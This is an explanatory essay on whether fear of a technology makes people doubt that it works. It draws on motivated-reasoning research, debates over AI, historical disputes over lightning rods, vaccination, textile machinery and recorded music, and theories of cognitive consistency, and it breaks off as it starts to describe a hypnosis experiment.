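# Does fear of a technology make people doubt that it works?

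## How fear of a technology and doubt about it can be connected

People who oppose a technology often say both that it is dangerous and that it does not work, and they did so long before computers. One suspicion is that people who dread a machine want it to fail, so they persuade themselves that it does. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a person's conclusion depends on what they want to conclude as well as on the evidence. But people can also hold both beliefs for reasons unrelated to what they want, and some of those reasons are good.

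Cory Doctorow, a novelist and long-standing critic of technology companies, argues both that artificial intelligence (AI) can't do people's jobs and that using it for them is dangerous. In March 2025, when the US government was cutting staff and bringing in AI tools, he published a post called *AI can't do your job* on his blog, Pluralistic. He wrote that a salesman could persuade a boss to replace a worker with a chatbot that could not do the work. He compared the result to filling the government's walls with asbestos, which kills people by the thousand.

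Doctorow's argument can be explained without assuming that he is frightened of AI and comforting himself. The danger he describes comes from employers who believe that the chatbot works when it doesn't, so its uselessness is part of the danger. He also doesn't doubt every AI tool. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, from September 2025, he describes running about 30 hours of podcasts through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, to find a half-remembered quotation. He found it, and the transcripts were fairly reliable. None of this shows whether he was right about chatbots and jobs, and an answer that held for the chatbots of early 2025 may not hold for later ones.

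### Fear, dislike, moral objection and livelihood

Fear of a technology means expecting serious harm from it and feeling bad about that prospect. People can dislike a technology without expecting serious harm, as when an office worker just finds a chatbot's prose irritating. *Confronting and alleviating AI resistance in the workplace*, a review of research on employees, treats fears and antipathies as separate dimensions of resistance.

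Moral objection differs from both fear and doubt because it doesn't depend on results. To identify it, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* asks whether people would still object if AI turned out to be beneficial. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* covers work by Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley, who similarly separate resistance based on performance, such as accuracy, reliability and cost, from the view that using AI for certain purposes is wrong whatever the benefits. Someone who thinks no machine should hear a confession may be quite sure that a machine could do it fluently.

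Fear of a technology is a state of mind, distinct from the threat the technology may pose to a person's livelihood. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in *why smart people make weak arguments* (2026), describe freelance writers, translators and visual artists who are losing work to AI or have reason to expect to. These people have an interest in AI failing whether or not they are afraid of it. Someone with a secure job may also fear it.

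Any of these can lead to opposition, which means wanting a technology restricted or not used, for whatever reason. Outsiders can usually see the opposition but not what led to it. Calling an opponent fearful is a guess about how that person came to oppose the technology, and if the guess is wrong, fear can't explain the person's doubt.

### What people doubt

"It doesn't work" is no clearer than "they're afraid of it". In the narrowest sense, it is a claim about effectiveness, or how well a technology does its intended task, so it depends heavily on what that task is. Doctorow gives the example of a program that reads X-rays. A hospital could use it as a second opinion and have a radiologist look again at any scan on which the two disagree. Or it could fire all but one of its radiologists and have the one who remains check the program's results at high speed. The same program might do well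 as a second opinion and badly as a replacement for radiologists.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to define functionality and concluded that no simple definition is quite adequate. "Fitness for the intended use" fails when the intended use is impossible, as with programs meant to infer criminality from a face. Meeting the vendor's own specification isn't enough either, since what the vendor specified may not solve the problem.

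Whether a technology benefits society is a wider question than whether it works, because a tool can do its task very well and still leave people worse off. Kumar and colleagues collect criticisms of both kinds about chatbots. One is that chatbots invent legal cases, which is a complaint about effectiveness. Another is that data centres use too much water and electricity, which concerns benefit to society and not the quality of the chatbots' answers.

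People may also doubt future progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes AI companies struggling to explain both that today's AI will transform people's lives and that tomorrow's could be vastly more powerful. Many Americans compare the claim about today's AI with their own experience and wonder why it gets so much attention. A person can be unimpressed by this year's system and alarmed by the one that might exist in ten years without contradiction. Someone can also forecast bankruptcies without doubting progress. Doctorow expects a near-total collapse of AI investment, but he also expects the abilities of freely available models like Whisper to keep expanding.

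### Motivated reasoning

In the 1970s, psychologists began to question whether anyone had shown that people believe what they want to believe. A student who fails an exam and blames the exam, for example, may want to feel clever. But if the student has usually done well, a bad exam is the likelier explanation, and the student could conclude this without wanting to feel clever. Critics argued that researchers could reinterpret every supposed case of motivated reasoning without assuming such a wish.

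In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda replied by explaining how a wish could influence people's conclusions through ordinary thinking. She distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they consider most appropriate for finding it. Those with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it.

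Suppose a translator is trying out a translation program. If she has to decide by Friday whether to retrain for another career, she has a strong reason to be accurate, and she will probably test it on hard passages and check the output line by line. If she mostly wants to hear that her job is safe, she may remember the bad mistakes she has seen programs make and forget the pages that needed no correction. She doesn't notice that she is being selective, and thinks she has judged the program on the evidence. People can also want both accuracy and reassurance, and Kunda thought that they could examine evidence in depth and still reach a biased conclusion.

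Kunda held that people can't simply believe whatever they like, and this limit is the part of the theory that matters most for technology. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find evidence to support it. When the evidence against that conclusion is strong enough, they give it up. If the translator watches the program translate contracts well all afternoon, she can't go on believing that it is unable to do so, though she can still believe that it will never manage poetry. The theory therefore implies that motivated doubt should be modest and concentrated where there is little evidence: on new technologies, on tasks that nobody has measured, and on forecasts.

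Kunda also described how worry can lead to disbelief. A person notices feeling uneasy, infers that they are worried something might be true, and looks for conditions under which it would be false. In one of her examples, a reader meets an unwelcome research finding and reflects that there would be no need to believe it if the study's method were poor. The translator would worry that the program can do her job, and would find reasons to think the demonstration was unrepresentative.

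She left open how much the wish contributes to the doubt. It may only affect which question people ask. Someone who hopes that a machine is overrated asks "Is it overrated?", and because people testing any idea tend to look for cases that fit it, they find some. The wish need not influence their reasoning after that. But it might also keep people asking questions, so that once they find that the demonstration was fair, they ask whether the price is realistic, and then whether the company is honest. If the wish only affects the first question, someone who merely expects the machine to fail would go wrong in much the same way as someone who hopes it will, and it would be very hard to tell the two apart.

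Motivated reasoning also affects people who aren't afraid and people who think carefully. Dan Kahan, who studies how people come to disagree about facts, points out in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can steer slow, careful analysis as well as quick reactions, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to it. He also warns against noticing it only in those who disagree with us. An investor in an AI company has as good a reason to overrate the product as the translator has to underrate it, and both would be making the same kind of error. Kumar and colleagues begin with the enthusiasts, quoting predictions by Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggest that these men aren't lying but have probably come to believe their own publicity.

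A motivated belief can also be true. Kumar and colleagues attribute motivated reasoning to AI's critics but say that this doesn't refute any of the critics' arguments. They also acknowledge that writers and academics know a good deal about the institutions that AI is said to be damaging. A personal stake can tempt people to misjudge a technology, but it often also puts them in a good position to assess it.

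### Five explanations of the pairing

The doubt may have come first. Raji and colleagues observe that people can weigh a product's drawbacks against its benefits only if it works. Someone convinced that a program can't detect fraud has no reason to accept even a small risk that it will accuse the innocent. That person will sound fearful, because they object loudly to risks that a believer in the program would accept, though both may estimate those risks the same way. If doubt is behind the objection, good evidence that the program works should soften it.

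Fear and doubt may also have a common cause, most obviously distrust of the technology's makers. People who think a company is dishonest will discount its claims about the product and expect the company to harm them. Axios notes that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see hypocrisy or marketing. Cory Doctorow, who sees marketing, uses the word "inevitabilism" for the companies' strategy of persuading investors, governments and consumers that a race is on, according to The Tyee's *Cory Doctorow Predicts AI Bubble Will Burst* (2026). Such distrust may be well founded, and easing a distrustful person's fear wouldn't reduce their doubt. Another possible common cause is the affect heuristic, some people's habit of judging both risks and benefits by how good or bad a thing feels overall. Others adopt both beliefs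 from their friends, which Kumar and colleagues consider natural and probably rational.

Sometimes the harm people fear is that the technology will fail. Someone who expects a self-driving car to crash fears and doubts the car for the same reason, so there is no separate link between the fear and the doubt to explain. Doctorow's argument about chatbots is largely of this type.

Another explanation, the one that prompted this inquiry, is that fear biases people's reasoning. In VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, says the public accepts the story that AI is faltering because people are in denial, as in the first stage of grief, about the prospect of humans losing "cognitive supremacy". He offers this as a personal belief, and he has a commercial interest in AI. Kumar and colleagues similarly say that anxiety and anger lead intellectuals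 and artists to use any argument they can find.

The two charges involve different motives. In Rosenberg's account, the public wants comfort and finds it in the thought that AI doesn't work, whereas the critics in Kumar and colleagues' essay want to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, described the wish to win in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007). He wrote that people treat arguments as soldiers, so once they have picked a side they deny every benefit of the policy they dislike. He thought this was a mistake because an action with many consequences will normally have some good and some bad ones. A person who takes comfort in thinking a machine is useless can be expected to lose interest in banning it, while a campaigner who says it is useless will go on campaigning. The wish to win also doesn't require fear, since a moral objection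 or simple dislike could lead someone to take a side.

Finally, the doubt may be a debating point that the speaker doesn't believe. ICAR's *Kettle Argumentation* reproduces Sigmund Freud's story about a man whose neighbour accused him of returning a borrowed kettle damaged. The man replied that he had returned it undamaged, that it already had a hole in it when he borrowed it, and that he had never borrowed a kettle. The three defences can't all be true, but any one of them would clear him.

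Political arguments often combine objections that conflict with each other. In a passage of *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that appears in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman sorted the standard attacks on social reform into three types: perversity (the reform will worsen the problem it addresses), futility (it will make no difference) and jeopardy (it will endanger something already achieved). A writer on Hirschman in The New York Review of Books finds the first two together in the American debate on gun control, where opponents say both that restrictions will increase violence and that they will have essentially no effect. This is similar in form to calling a technology both dangerous and useless, even though there is no new technology for people to fear.

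People can also give survey answers they don't believe in order to signal a stance, which researchers call expressive responding. A group can also seem to contradict itself when none of its members does. If half the opponents of a technology think it is too weak and the other half think it is too strong, both complaints will come from the same movement, though each person makes only one of them.

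### Harm from failure and harm from success

So far "harm" has covered two different things. One is harm from failure, which occurs because a technology works badly. Raji and colleagues give many examples. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software misidentified him.

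Harm from success occurs because a technology works well. A machine that does an operator's job equally well for less money puts the operator out of work. A language model that writes convincing prose can fill a propaganda campaign with it, and the harm grows as the prose improves. A single technology can threaten harm from both failure and success. Facial recognition can send the police to the wrong address when it makes mistakes, and if it never made any, a government could use it to find every person who attended a protest.

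Let *p* be a person's estimate of the chance that the technology will do its task, and let *H* be the size of the harm. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H* if the harm comes from failure and *p* × *H* if it comes from success. If *H* is 100 and the person becomes more doubtful, so that *p* drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the expected harm from failure rises from 10 to 80, while the expected harm from success falls from 90 to 20.

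When people fear the harm a technology would do if it failed, more doubt logically means more fear, so finding the two together is no evidence for or against wishful thinking. Fearing the harm it would do if it worked requires giving it at least some chance of working, so all else equal, the more doubtful person should be less afraid. If the people who dread being replaced by a machine are also the ones who insist it can't do the job, the content of their fear can't be what led them to doubt it. This makes fear of a technology's success the clearer test of wishful thinking. Finding such fear and doubt together would also count against the idea that the doubt came first, since by the same reasoning an earlier doubt would have kept the fear down.

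The wish for comfort would also push belief in opposite directions in the two cases. Disbelief brings relief only when the danger comes from the technology working, whereas a nervous aeroplane passenger would very much like to believe that aeroplanes work. If fear breeds doubt through the wish for comfort, people who fear being replaced by a technology should be more inclined to doubt that it works, and people who fear a crash should be less inclined to.

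The test doesn't work in every case. If *H* is enormous, a person can think success unlikely and still be very frightened, as with a disaster that has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The fear and the doubt may also concern different dates or different tasks. Job loss, the standard example of harm from success, doesn't always depend on the technology succeeding. According to Doctorow in Pluralistic, the worker loses the job because the boss believes that the chatbot works, whether or not it does. A machine may also be plainly worse than the worker but cheap enough to be worth using. A worker who says "it will take my job and it's no good at it" could therefore be right on both counts. The test is fair only when the person fears that the machine will do a task well and doubts that it can do that same task over the same period.

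Even a fair test does not rule out distrust, biased reasoning or debating tactics as explanations for a link between fear and doubt. To separate them, a researcher would have to change how afraid people are without changing their trust in the technology's makers, then see whether their estimate of how well the technology works changes. Participants would also need a reason to answer honestly.

### The opposite prediction

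Fear might instead make a technology seem more powerful, and some experimental evidence points in this direction. Frightened people look for signs of the threat, and overestimating a danger is often less harmful than missing one. Campaigners have a separate reason to exaggerate a technology's power, since few people will join a movement against something they think has no effect.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. Raji and colleagues repeat Vinsel's example of disinformation researchers who accepted technology companies' own claims about how strongly recommendation algorithms influence what people buy and how they vote. They add the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy with a fearsome reputation, whose product was barely better than chance at assigning people the right personality scores.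 Raji and colleagues were writing in 2022, mostly about systems from the previous decade, and their low opinion of those systems doesn't carry over to later ones. But they also point out that anyone who fears AI will work too well has to suppose that it works, which is true of later systems too.

The opposite prediction, that fear makes people think a technology is more capable, is hard to test for the same reason. If the most frightened people in a survey also rate the technology as the most capable, fear may have raised their estimates, or they may have formed the estimates first and been frightened by them. Kunda's theory predicts the direction of the effect only if someone specifies, before seeing the answers, which conclusion a frightened person would prefer. A campaigner against the technology may want it to be worthless, so that nobody will miss it, or formidable, so that everybody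 will help to stop it, and either wish would count as a directional goal.

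## What opponents said about four earlier technologies, 1750s to 1930s

Enough writing survives from the disputes over lightning rods, smallpox vaccination, textile machinery and recorded music to show what opponents feared and how well they thought each technology worked. They expected harm in all four cases but didn't always deny that the technology worked, and the textile workers and musicians objected largely because it did.

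### Lightning rods

Around 1750 Benjamin Franklin proposed fixing pointed iron rods to the tops of buildings and running a wire from each into the ground. He thought the sharp point might draw electricity silently out of a cloud before lightning struck, and that if lightning struck anyway, the metal would carry it into the earth. In May 1752, during a thunderstorm at Marly-la-Ville near Paris, a retired soldier drew sparks from a tall rod on insulating supports. The experiment showed that thunderclouds are electrified, as the atmospheric physicist Philip Krider explains in Physics Today (2006), but it didn't show that a rod could protect a house.

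The Abbé Jean-Antoine Nollet, then France's leading experimenter with electricity, accepted that lightning was electrical but not that rods gave protection. In his *Lettres sur l'électricité* (1753), he noted that he had suggested the likeness between lightning and electricity some years earlier, and he agreed that metal points had some power to draw off a charge. But he couldn't believe that a storm cloud big enough to cover a large city would empty itself in a few minutes through a needle as thick as a finger. He compared this to laying little tubes beside a torrent to prevent a flood. He also argued that most church steeples ended in pointed crosses, and lightning had always struck them. Experimenters at Saint-Germain-en-Laye had found that blunt rods, horizontal rods, wood and living bodies all became electrified in a storm, even four feet above the ground, so Nollet saw nothing special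 about a pointed rod on a roof.

Nollet had also repeated some of Franklin's indoor experiments. Franklin had written that a man holding a needle twelve inches from a metal conductor would stop it from charging. Nollet tried this with many conductors and at shorter distances, and the needle never did more than weaken the charge. His case was respectable for 1752, when the first protective rods had only just gone up in Philadelphia and there was hardly any record of what happened when lightning hit one. William Watson, who summarised the book for the Royal Society in Nollet and Watson's *An Account of a Treatise, Presented to the Royal Society*, still recommended running a wire from a ship's masthead to the sea, since it was cheap and easy.

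Nollet thought the supporters of lightning rods were the ones engaged in wishful thinking. He wrote that when a discovery looks useful, scientists tend to promise great things, and the public readily believes them because it wants those things and loves marvels. Franklin unintentionally lent this some support in 1769, when he remarked that a rod might save someone from lightning only once in a lifetime but could relieve them of the dread of it a hundred times. People who were frightened of thunder therefore had a reason to hope that rods worked.

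The dangers Nollet described in the *Lettres* were mainly to experimenters, such as a man in Florence whom a shock sent staggering back four paces. In August 1753, Georg Wilhelm Richmann died in St Petersburg while measuring a storm's effect on an insulated rod. According to Krider, Nollet used the death to turn the public against grounded rods as well, although a properly grounded rod, unlike an insulated one, gives the current a path into the earth. In a letter of July 1768 (*The Works of Benjamin Franklin, Vol. V*, 1904), Franklin complained that Nollet rejected outside conductors as "useless or dangerous".

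The phrase is Franklin's summary of Nollet, and its two objections are compatible. A rod that drew lightning to a house and then failed to carry it away would be useless because it was dangerous. The harm would come from the failure, so anyone who doubted the rod had good reason to fear it. By 1768 the doubt was harder to defend, because Franklin could point to more than twelve years in North America during which, he wrote, lightning had not materially hurt any house with a rod.

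Franklin blamed Nollet's doubt on the preconceptions of learned men, as he put it in the letter, rather than on fear. In his autobiography, he recalled that Nollet had a fashionable theory of electricity of his own and at first took Franklin's book for a fabrication by enemies in Paris. Two of Nollet's rivals there, Buffon and Dalibard, were behind the French translation of the book and ignored Nollet's work in the short history of electricity that came with it. Another French opponent, a lawyer called Rabiqueau, also had a theory to promote. In his *Relation curieuse et intéressante*, he claimed that a lightning strike in May 1756 proved the pointed rods a deception and confirmed his own system of "elementary fire".

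Ordinary people had other objections. When the physician John Lining tried to put up a rod in Charleston in 1753, the locals protested that it would interfere with the will of God or might attract lightning. The first complaint assumes that the rod works. Three decades later, a M. de Vissery's neighbours at Saint-Omer in northern France also objected to the rod on his chimney. They thought it sacrilegious and some wanted to blow up the house, according to The Irish Times' *Lightning Reactions*. The aldermen ordered him to take the rod down, and he appealed. *The Lawyer and the Lightning Rod* (2008) describes how his young lawyer, Maximilien Robespierre, won the case in 1783.

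Nollet was right to object that a rod was too small to drain a cloud of its electricity. The current that leaks from a sharp point is usually less than a few hundred millionths of an ampere, while a direct strike delivers tens of thousands of amperes, roughly a hundred million times as much. But it didn't follow that a rod couldn't protect a house. Most authorities now agree, Krider reports, that a rod works by controlling where lightning strikes and guiding the current to the ground.

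The fear also had some basis. Franklin had designed the first rods for tiny currents, with thin conductors that hooked together and could run inside the walls. In South Carolina, lightning vaporised the brass points of one rod, unhooked several of its joints and loosened nearly all the staples that held it to the house. Krider thinks these early installations could have been disastrous. Franklin's sturdier design of 1762 is the basis of modern codes.

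### Smallpox vaccination

The English campaign against vaccination openly argued both that it didn't work and that it was dangerous. Vaccination gave people cowpox, a mild disease, to protect them from smallpox. England made it compulsory for infants in 1853 and fined parents who refused. Alfred Russel Wallace, the naturalist who had arrived at the theory of natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, was one of the campaign's best-known supporters. In the title of an 1885 pamphlet on 45 years of official statistics, he promised to prove vaccination "both Useless and Dangerous", according to the LSHTM library blog post *Alfred Russel Wallace (1823-1913)* (2021).

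In *Vaccination a Delusion* (1898), Wallace argued mostly from statistics on smallpox deaths in London, Scotland, Ireland and continental Europe. Smallpox deaths had fallen along with deaths from other infectious diseases, and he credited better sanitation. He also noted that a terrible epidemic had come in 1871 and 1872, long after vaccination became compulsory. He considered two "great experiments" conclusive: the army and navy, where revaccinated men still died of smallpox, and Leicester, where few people died of it although most parents had stopped having their children vaccinated.

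Doctors answered that vaccinated patients survived smallpox far more often than unvaccinated ones. Wallace distrusted their records. A severe rash can hide a vaccination scar, so doctors might have counted vaccinated patients with the worst cases as unvaccinated.

This worry about the hospital figures was reasonable, but Wallace's own figures couldn't show whether vaccination worked either. Sanitation, the isolation of patients and the virulence of the disease can all differ between places and decades, so a fair test has to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same outbreak. Protection also wears off, so adults vaccinated as infants could still catch smallpox in 1871. Wallace was wrong on the main point, since vaccination does prevent smallpox, and by 1980 a worldwide campaign of vaccinating people and containing outbreaks had eradicated it. He was right that other measures mattered,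 and isolating the sick contributed a good deal to Leicester's success.

The danger was also real, though much rarer than campaigners suggested. Doctors often vaccinated from arm to arm, using fluid from one child's blister to vaccinate the next, and this occasionally passed on syphilis. The risk didn't depend on whether vaccination worked, because a child could be protected against smallpox and still catch syphilis. But for a parent who thought vaccination gave no protection, even a slight risk was reason enough to refuse. Wallace also objected to compulsion. The subtitle of his 1898 book called the penal enforcement of vaccination a crime, and someone who was sure that vaccination worked could have agreed.

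### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Wallace made a stronger claim in *A Summary of the Proofs That Vaccination Does Not Prevent Small-pox* (1904), published by the National Anti-Vaccination League. In the rest of the title, he asserted that vaccination led to more smallpox. Albert Hirschman classified this type of argument against reform as perversity. He began with it in a lecture at the University of Michigan, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), and his 1991 book also covered futility and jeopardy.

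The three types of argument differ in what they imply about results. For vaccination, futility means that it has almost no effect on the number of smallpox deaths, and perversity means that it increases that number. These can't both be true of the same deaths. Jeopardy is the only one of the three that an opponent who thinks the technology works can use, because it doesn't depend on how vaccination affects deaths. Someone can accept that vaccination saves many lives and still oppose compulsion because it endangers a liberty that parents already have.

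The futility argument also conflicts with the perversity argument, because a measure too weak to change much can't be strong enough to do damage. A review of Hirschman's book in Chronicles discusses welfare payments, which Hirschman argued can have a perverse effect on the poor only if they reach the poor. So a critic who says the money never gets there can't also blame it for corrupting them.

The reviewer isn't convinced that the two arguments about the modern welfare state exclude each other. A critic could combine them by arguing that some of the money might not reach the people it is meant for and the rest might do harm. Or the critic might be unsure, and mean that the payments will be useless at best and harmful at worst, which is one way to read the remark that Franklin attributed to Nollet.

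Wallace was mistaken about the facts, but his titles of 1885 and 1904 don't show that he contradicted himself. The 1885 title is consistent if it means that vaccination was useless against smallpox and dangerous because it spread other diseases. The 1904 title is also consistent, because a vaccine that increases smallpox has failed to prevent it. Such a vaccine would be useless in the sense of failing at its purpose, though not in the sense of having no effect. In later disputes, such as the one over missile defence, it is also worth checking whether both complaints concern the same result.

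### Textile machinery

The Luddites of the English Midlands were framework knitters who earned their living on a machine, the hand-worked stocking frame, though people now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes machines. They objected to how some employers used wide frames. In March 1811 they began smashing frames in the villages around Nottingham, and for several weeks they attacked almost every night without being caught.

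Kevin Binfield, who has studied the Luddites' own texts, describes their grievances on a Murray State University page. A wide frame could produce large amounts of cheap knitted material, which workers then cut up and sewed into stockings. The knitters considered these "cut-ups" shoddy compared with stockings knitted in one piece without seams. They also objected to "colts", workers who hadn't served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. At Kimberley, Luddites targeted some frames because their owner had reportedly been teaching people who were not apprentices.

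The knitters called the stockings shoddy, but they didn't deny that the wide frame was productive. They complained that it made too many stockings, not that it made no more for the money than an ordinary frame. A machine can do well on output and cost but badly on durability. Shoddy stockings could even be part of the threat, if they undercut good ones and gave the whole trade a poor name.

The Luddites mainly feared the harm that machines would do if they worked. Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2015) collects letters, petitions, songs and proclamations from the Midlands, the north-west and Yorkshire between 1811 and 1816. The protesters blamed mechanisation for unemployment, poverty and hunger, which a machine that produced nothing would hardly have caused. Frame-breaking also fits badly with the idea that people who fear a machine comfort themselves by thinking it useless. It doesn't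 prove that the breakers thought the frames efficient, though, since knitters were also demanding better-paid work and breaking a frame put pressure on its owner.

They had a point about quality, because a cut-up stocking had seams that a fully fashioned one lacked. Their account of the hardship was partly right, but machinery and employers' practices weren't the only reasons for low wages and lack of work in 1811, because war had also disrupted trade. Many framework knitters remained poor for decades afterwards. Machines made clothing cheaper, which benefited society but did little for knitters who had lost the income to buy it.

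### Recorded music

After *The Jazz Singer* appeared in 1927, cinemas could play recorded music in time with a film and didn't need an orchestra. Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, estimated that 10,000 musicians were out of work, according to Time's *Weber v. Robots* (1929). Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) says 5,000 union members lost their jobs to synchronised sound.

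The union responded with an advertising campaign. In October 1929, some 600 newspapers carried a picture of a robot roughly plucking a harp beside a weeping muse and a howling dog. The union set up a Music Defense League the next year, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* puts the League's spending at more than $500,000.

The advertisements attacked the quality of "canned music". In one, quoted in Fox (1929), *Charge That Sound Dehumanizes Music Is Answered by Industry*, the union predicted that people would flock to see a mechanical man play the harp, but that few would expect "an artistic treat". In another, published in The Nation and reproduced on the history website Bunk, it conceded that "Machinery can do many things well, from a utilitarian viewpoint", but it didn't count music among them. The union could accept that a machine might fill a cinema with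 sound every night and still maintain that it produced only "a pale shadow" of real music.

The union feared what would follow from the machine's success. In an advertisement of March 1931, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Robots vs Musicians (1931)*, it predicted monotony in the theatre, corruption of taste and the destruction of art if mechanical music replaced living music. In Hirschman's terms this is jeopardy, because it concerns something valuable that people already had. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* lists titles that make the robot sound formidable, such as "Is Art to Have a Tyrant?" and "Robot at the Helm". But Black Gate notes that in April 1930 the union also announced, falsely, that the robot was on the run. A month earlier it had boasted that 1,785,229 people had joined the League in sixty days. Describing the robot as either formidable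 or retreating can help with recruitment, so neither claim is a reliable guide to what the musicians believed.

Readers could judge the sound for themselves at the nearest cinema. Fox, writing in a trade paper, reported that cinema owners defended recorded music on the grounds that it raised standards. Whether it did must have depended on the cinema, since a big-city audience might lose a good orchestra, while a small town used to one pianist might hear an orchestra for the first time. Some union members in Hollywood welcomed the change, perhaps because the studios needed musicians to make the recordings.

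The musicians were right about their jobs, since cinemas never brought the orchestras back. Their prediction about art was much too strong, because live music survived, though nobody could measure whether public taste had declined.

Of the four groups, the musicians came closest to fearing that a machine would succeed at a task while doubting that it could do that task. They feared that recordings would replace them in cinemas and doubted that recordings could be art. But these are different tasks, since a cinema owner could replace musicians with recordings that weren't art.

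### Historical disputes as evidence

The framework knitters and the musicians saw machines as a threat but accepted that they were productive or useful, so fear of a machine doesn't always lead people to deny that it works. Nollet's case shows that a doubter can have both serious arguments and a damaged reputation. But four cases can't show how common any of this is, and they don't include a comparison with people who had the same information and were less afraid.

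These opponents are also remembered because rods, vaccines, textile machines and sound films all succeeded. People who correctly called a bad technology useless and dangerous tend to be forgotten along with it. Franklin's letter of 1768 preserves an example. For centuries churches had rung consecrated bells to drive away storms. Franklin observed that this didn't work and that lightning seemed to strike steeples while the bells were ringing, and Nollet warned that it could travel down the ropes to the ringers. Nobody now wonders whether either man was in denial when he called the practice useless or dangerous.

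Chronicles accuses Hirschman of the related mistake of inferring that new charges of perversity, futility and jeopardy are false or wildly exaggerated because the old ones failed. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a collection of technologies that prevailed over their opponents would be a poor basis for such an inference.

The surviving texts, such as Wallace's pamphlets and the union's advertisements, are advocacy, and advocates choose arguments they think will persuade. A musician who thought the new films sounded good would have had no reason to say so in an advertisement against them.

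The dates only partly show whether fear caused Nollet's doubts. The French Academy of Sciences approved his book for printing in November 1752, almost nine months before Richmann died, so Richmann's death can't have caused the doubts in it. But the book already contained the story of the shock in Florence, and people don't necessarily publish their beliefs in the order they formed them. We also can't tell from the letters what Nollet would have thought of the rods if the news from Florence had been better, or if his rivals had given him due credit.

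## Theories of mental consistency and the nuclear weapons debates, 1940s to 1980s

In the 1940s and 1950s, psychologists developed theories of how feelings and beliefs come to agree. In 1960, Milton Rosenberg published an experiment in which he used hypnosis to change people's feelings and then measured their beliefs, a test that was not possible in the case of Nollet and lightning rods. The political scientist Robert Jervis later found a similar pattern in arguments about nuclear weapons, where people's opinions on separate questions tended to favor the same side.

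### Balance and dissonance

Fritz Heider (1946), in *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization*, proposed that people feel tension when their attitudes clash, and tend to change something to remove it. He worked with small sets of relationships as one person sees them, each positive or negative. Liking and admiring are positive, and so is any bond that makes two things belong together, such as owning something or causing it. A set of three relationships is balanced if all three are positive, or if two are negative and one is positive.

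Suppose a voter detests an arms company whose interceptor shoots down a missile in a test, and she would welcome anything that could stop a missile. Her attitude is negative to the company and positive to the interception. The link between the company and the interception is also positive, because the company brought it about. One minus and two pluses multiply to a minus, so the set is unbalanced. She could restore balance by warming to the company, by deciding that stopping a missile is nothing to be glad of, or by breaking the link and concluding that the company rigged the test.

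That last conclusion is a doubt about effectiveness, and dislike alone is enough to prompt it. But Heider's rule doesn't predict which of the three changes she will make. She may make none and go on feeling tense.

Under the rule, she also has a reason to doubt only the results she would welcome. Suppose the same company makes a bomb that can flatten a city. She dislikes both the company and the result, and she holds the company responsible for that result. Two minuses and a plus are balanced, so she can believe in the bomb's full power without strain. If Heider was right, opponents of a technology should tend to underrate its benefits but not its power to do harm. Opponents of nuclear weapons, for instance, rarely claimed that the bombs wouldn't work.

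Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance is about thoughts that don't fit together, especially when one of them is about something the person has done. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested it on male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them one dollar, and others twenty, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5.

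Students who told no lie rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Those paid twenty dollars to lie rated them −0.05, and those paid one dollar rated them +1.35, with 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith took the discomfort to depend on *D* / (*D* + *C*), where *D* is the total of the thoughts that clash with having told the lie and *C* is the total of those that justify it. If *D* is 4 and one dollar makes *C* equal to 1, the fraction is 0.8, and if twenty dollars raises *C* to 12, it falls to 0.25. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, so those students could go on thinking the tasks were dull. Students paid one dollar had little justification and could feel better by deciding that they had enjoyed the tasks.

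Dissonance could therefore turn opposition into doubt. Someone who signs a petition calling a machine useless, without much reason to sign it, might come to believe the petition even if they don't fear the machine. But a 2024 replication across many laboratories has made this part of the theory less secure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes how students who wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees shifted towards that view, but those who were free to choose the topic shifted no more than those who had to write about it. Festinger's theory predicts that they would shift more, because students who had to write about the topic could justify their essays by saying they were told to. The students may instead have been persuaded by their own arguments. Earlier researchers used the same explanation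 for why people who improvise a speech change their minds more than people who only hear it, and it could also apply to campaigners, who improvise many speeches.

Festinger also thought that fear could make people believe in a danger instead of doubting it. After an earthquake in India in 1934, people who had felt the shock but seen no damage spread rumours of worse disasters to come. He suggested that they were already frightened and that the rumours gave them a reason to be. By the same reasoning, a person who feels uneasy about a machine without knowing why should come to think it more dangerous, and therefore more capable if the danger lies in its working well.

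### Rosenberg's hypnosis experiment

In most studies of attitudes, people who dislike something have also heard bad things about it, so nobody can tell whether the feeling or the information produced their beliefs. Rosenberg wanted to change the feeling without changing the information. Buechele (1977) describes how Rosenberg did this in *Hypnotically Induced Attitude Change, and Foreign Word Acquisition*.

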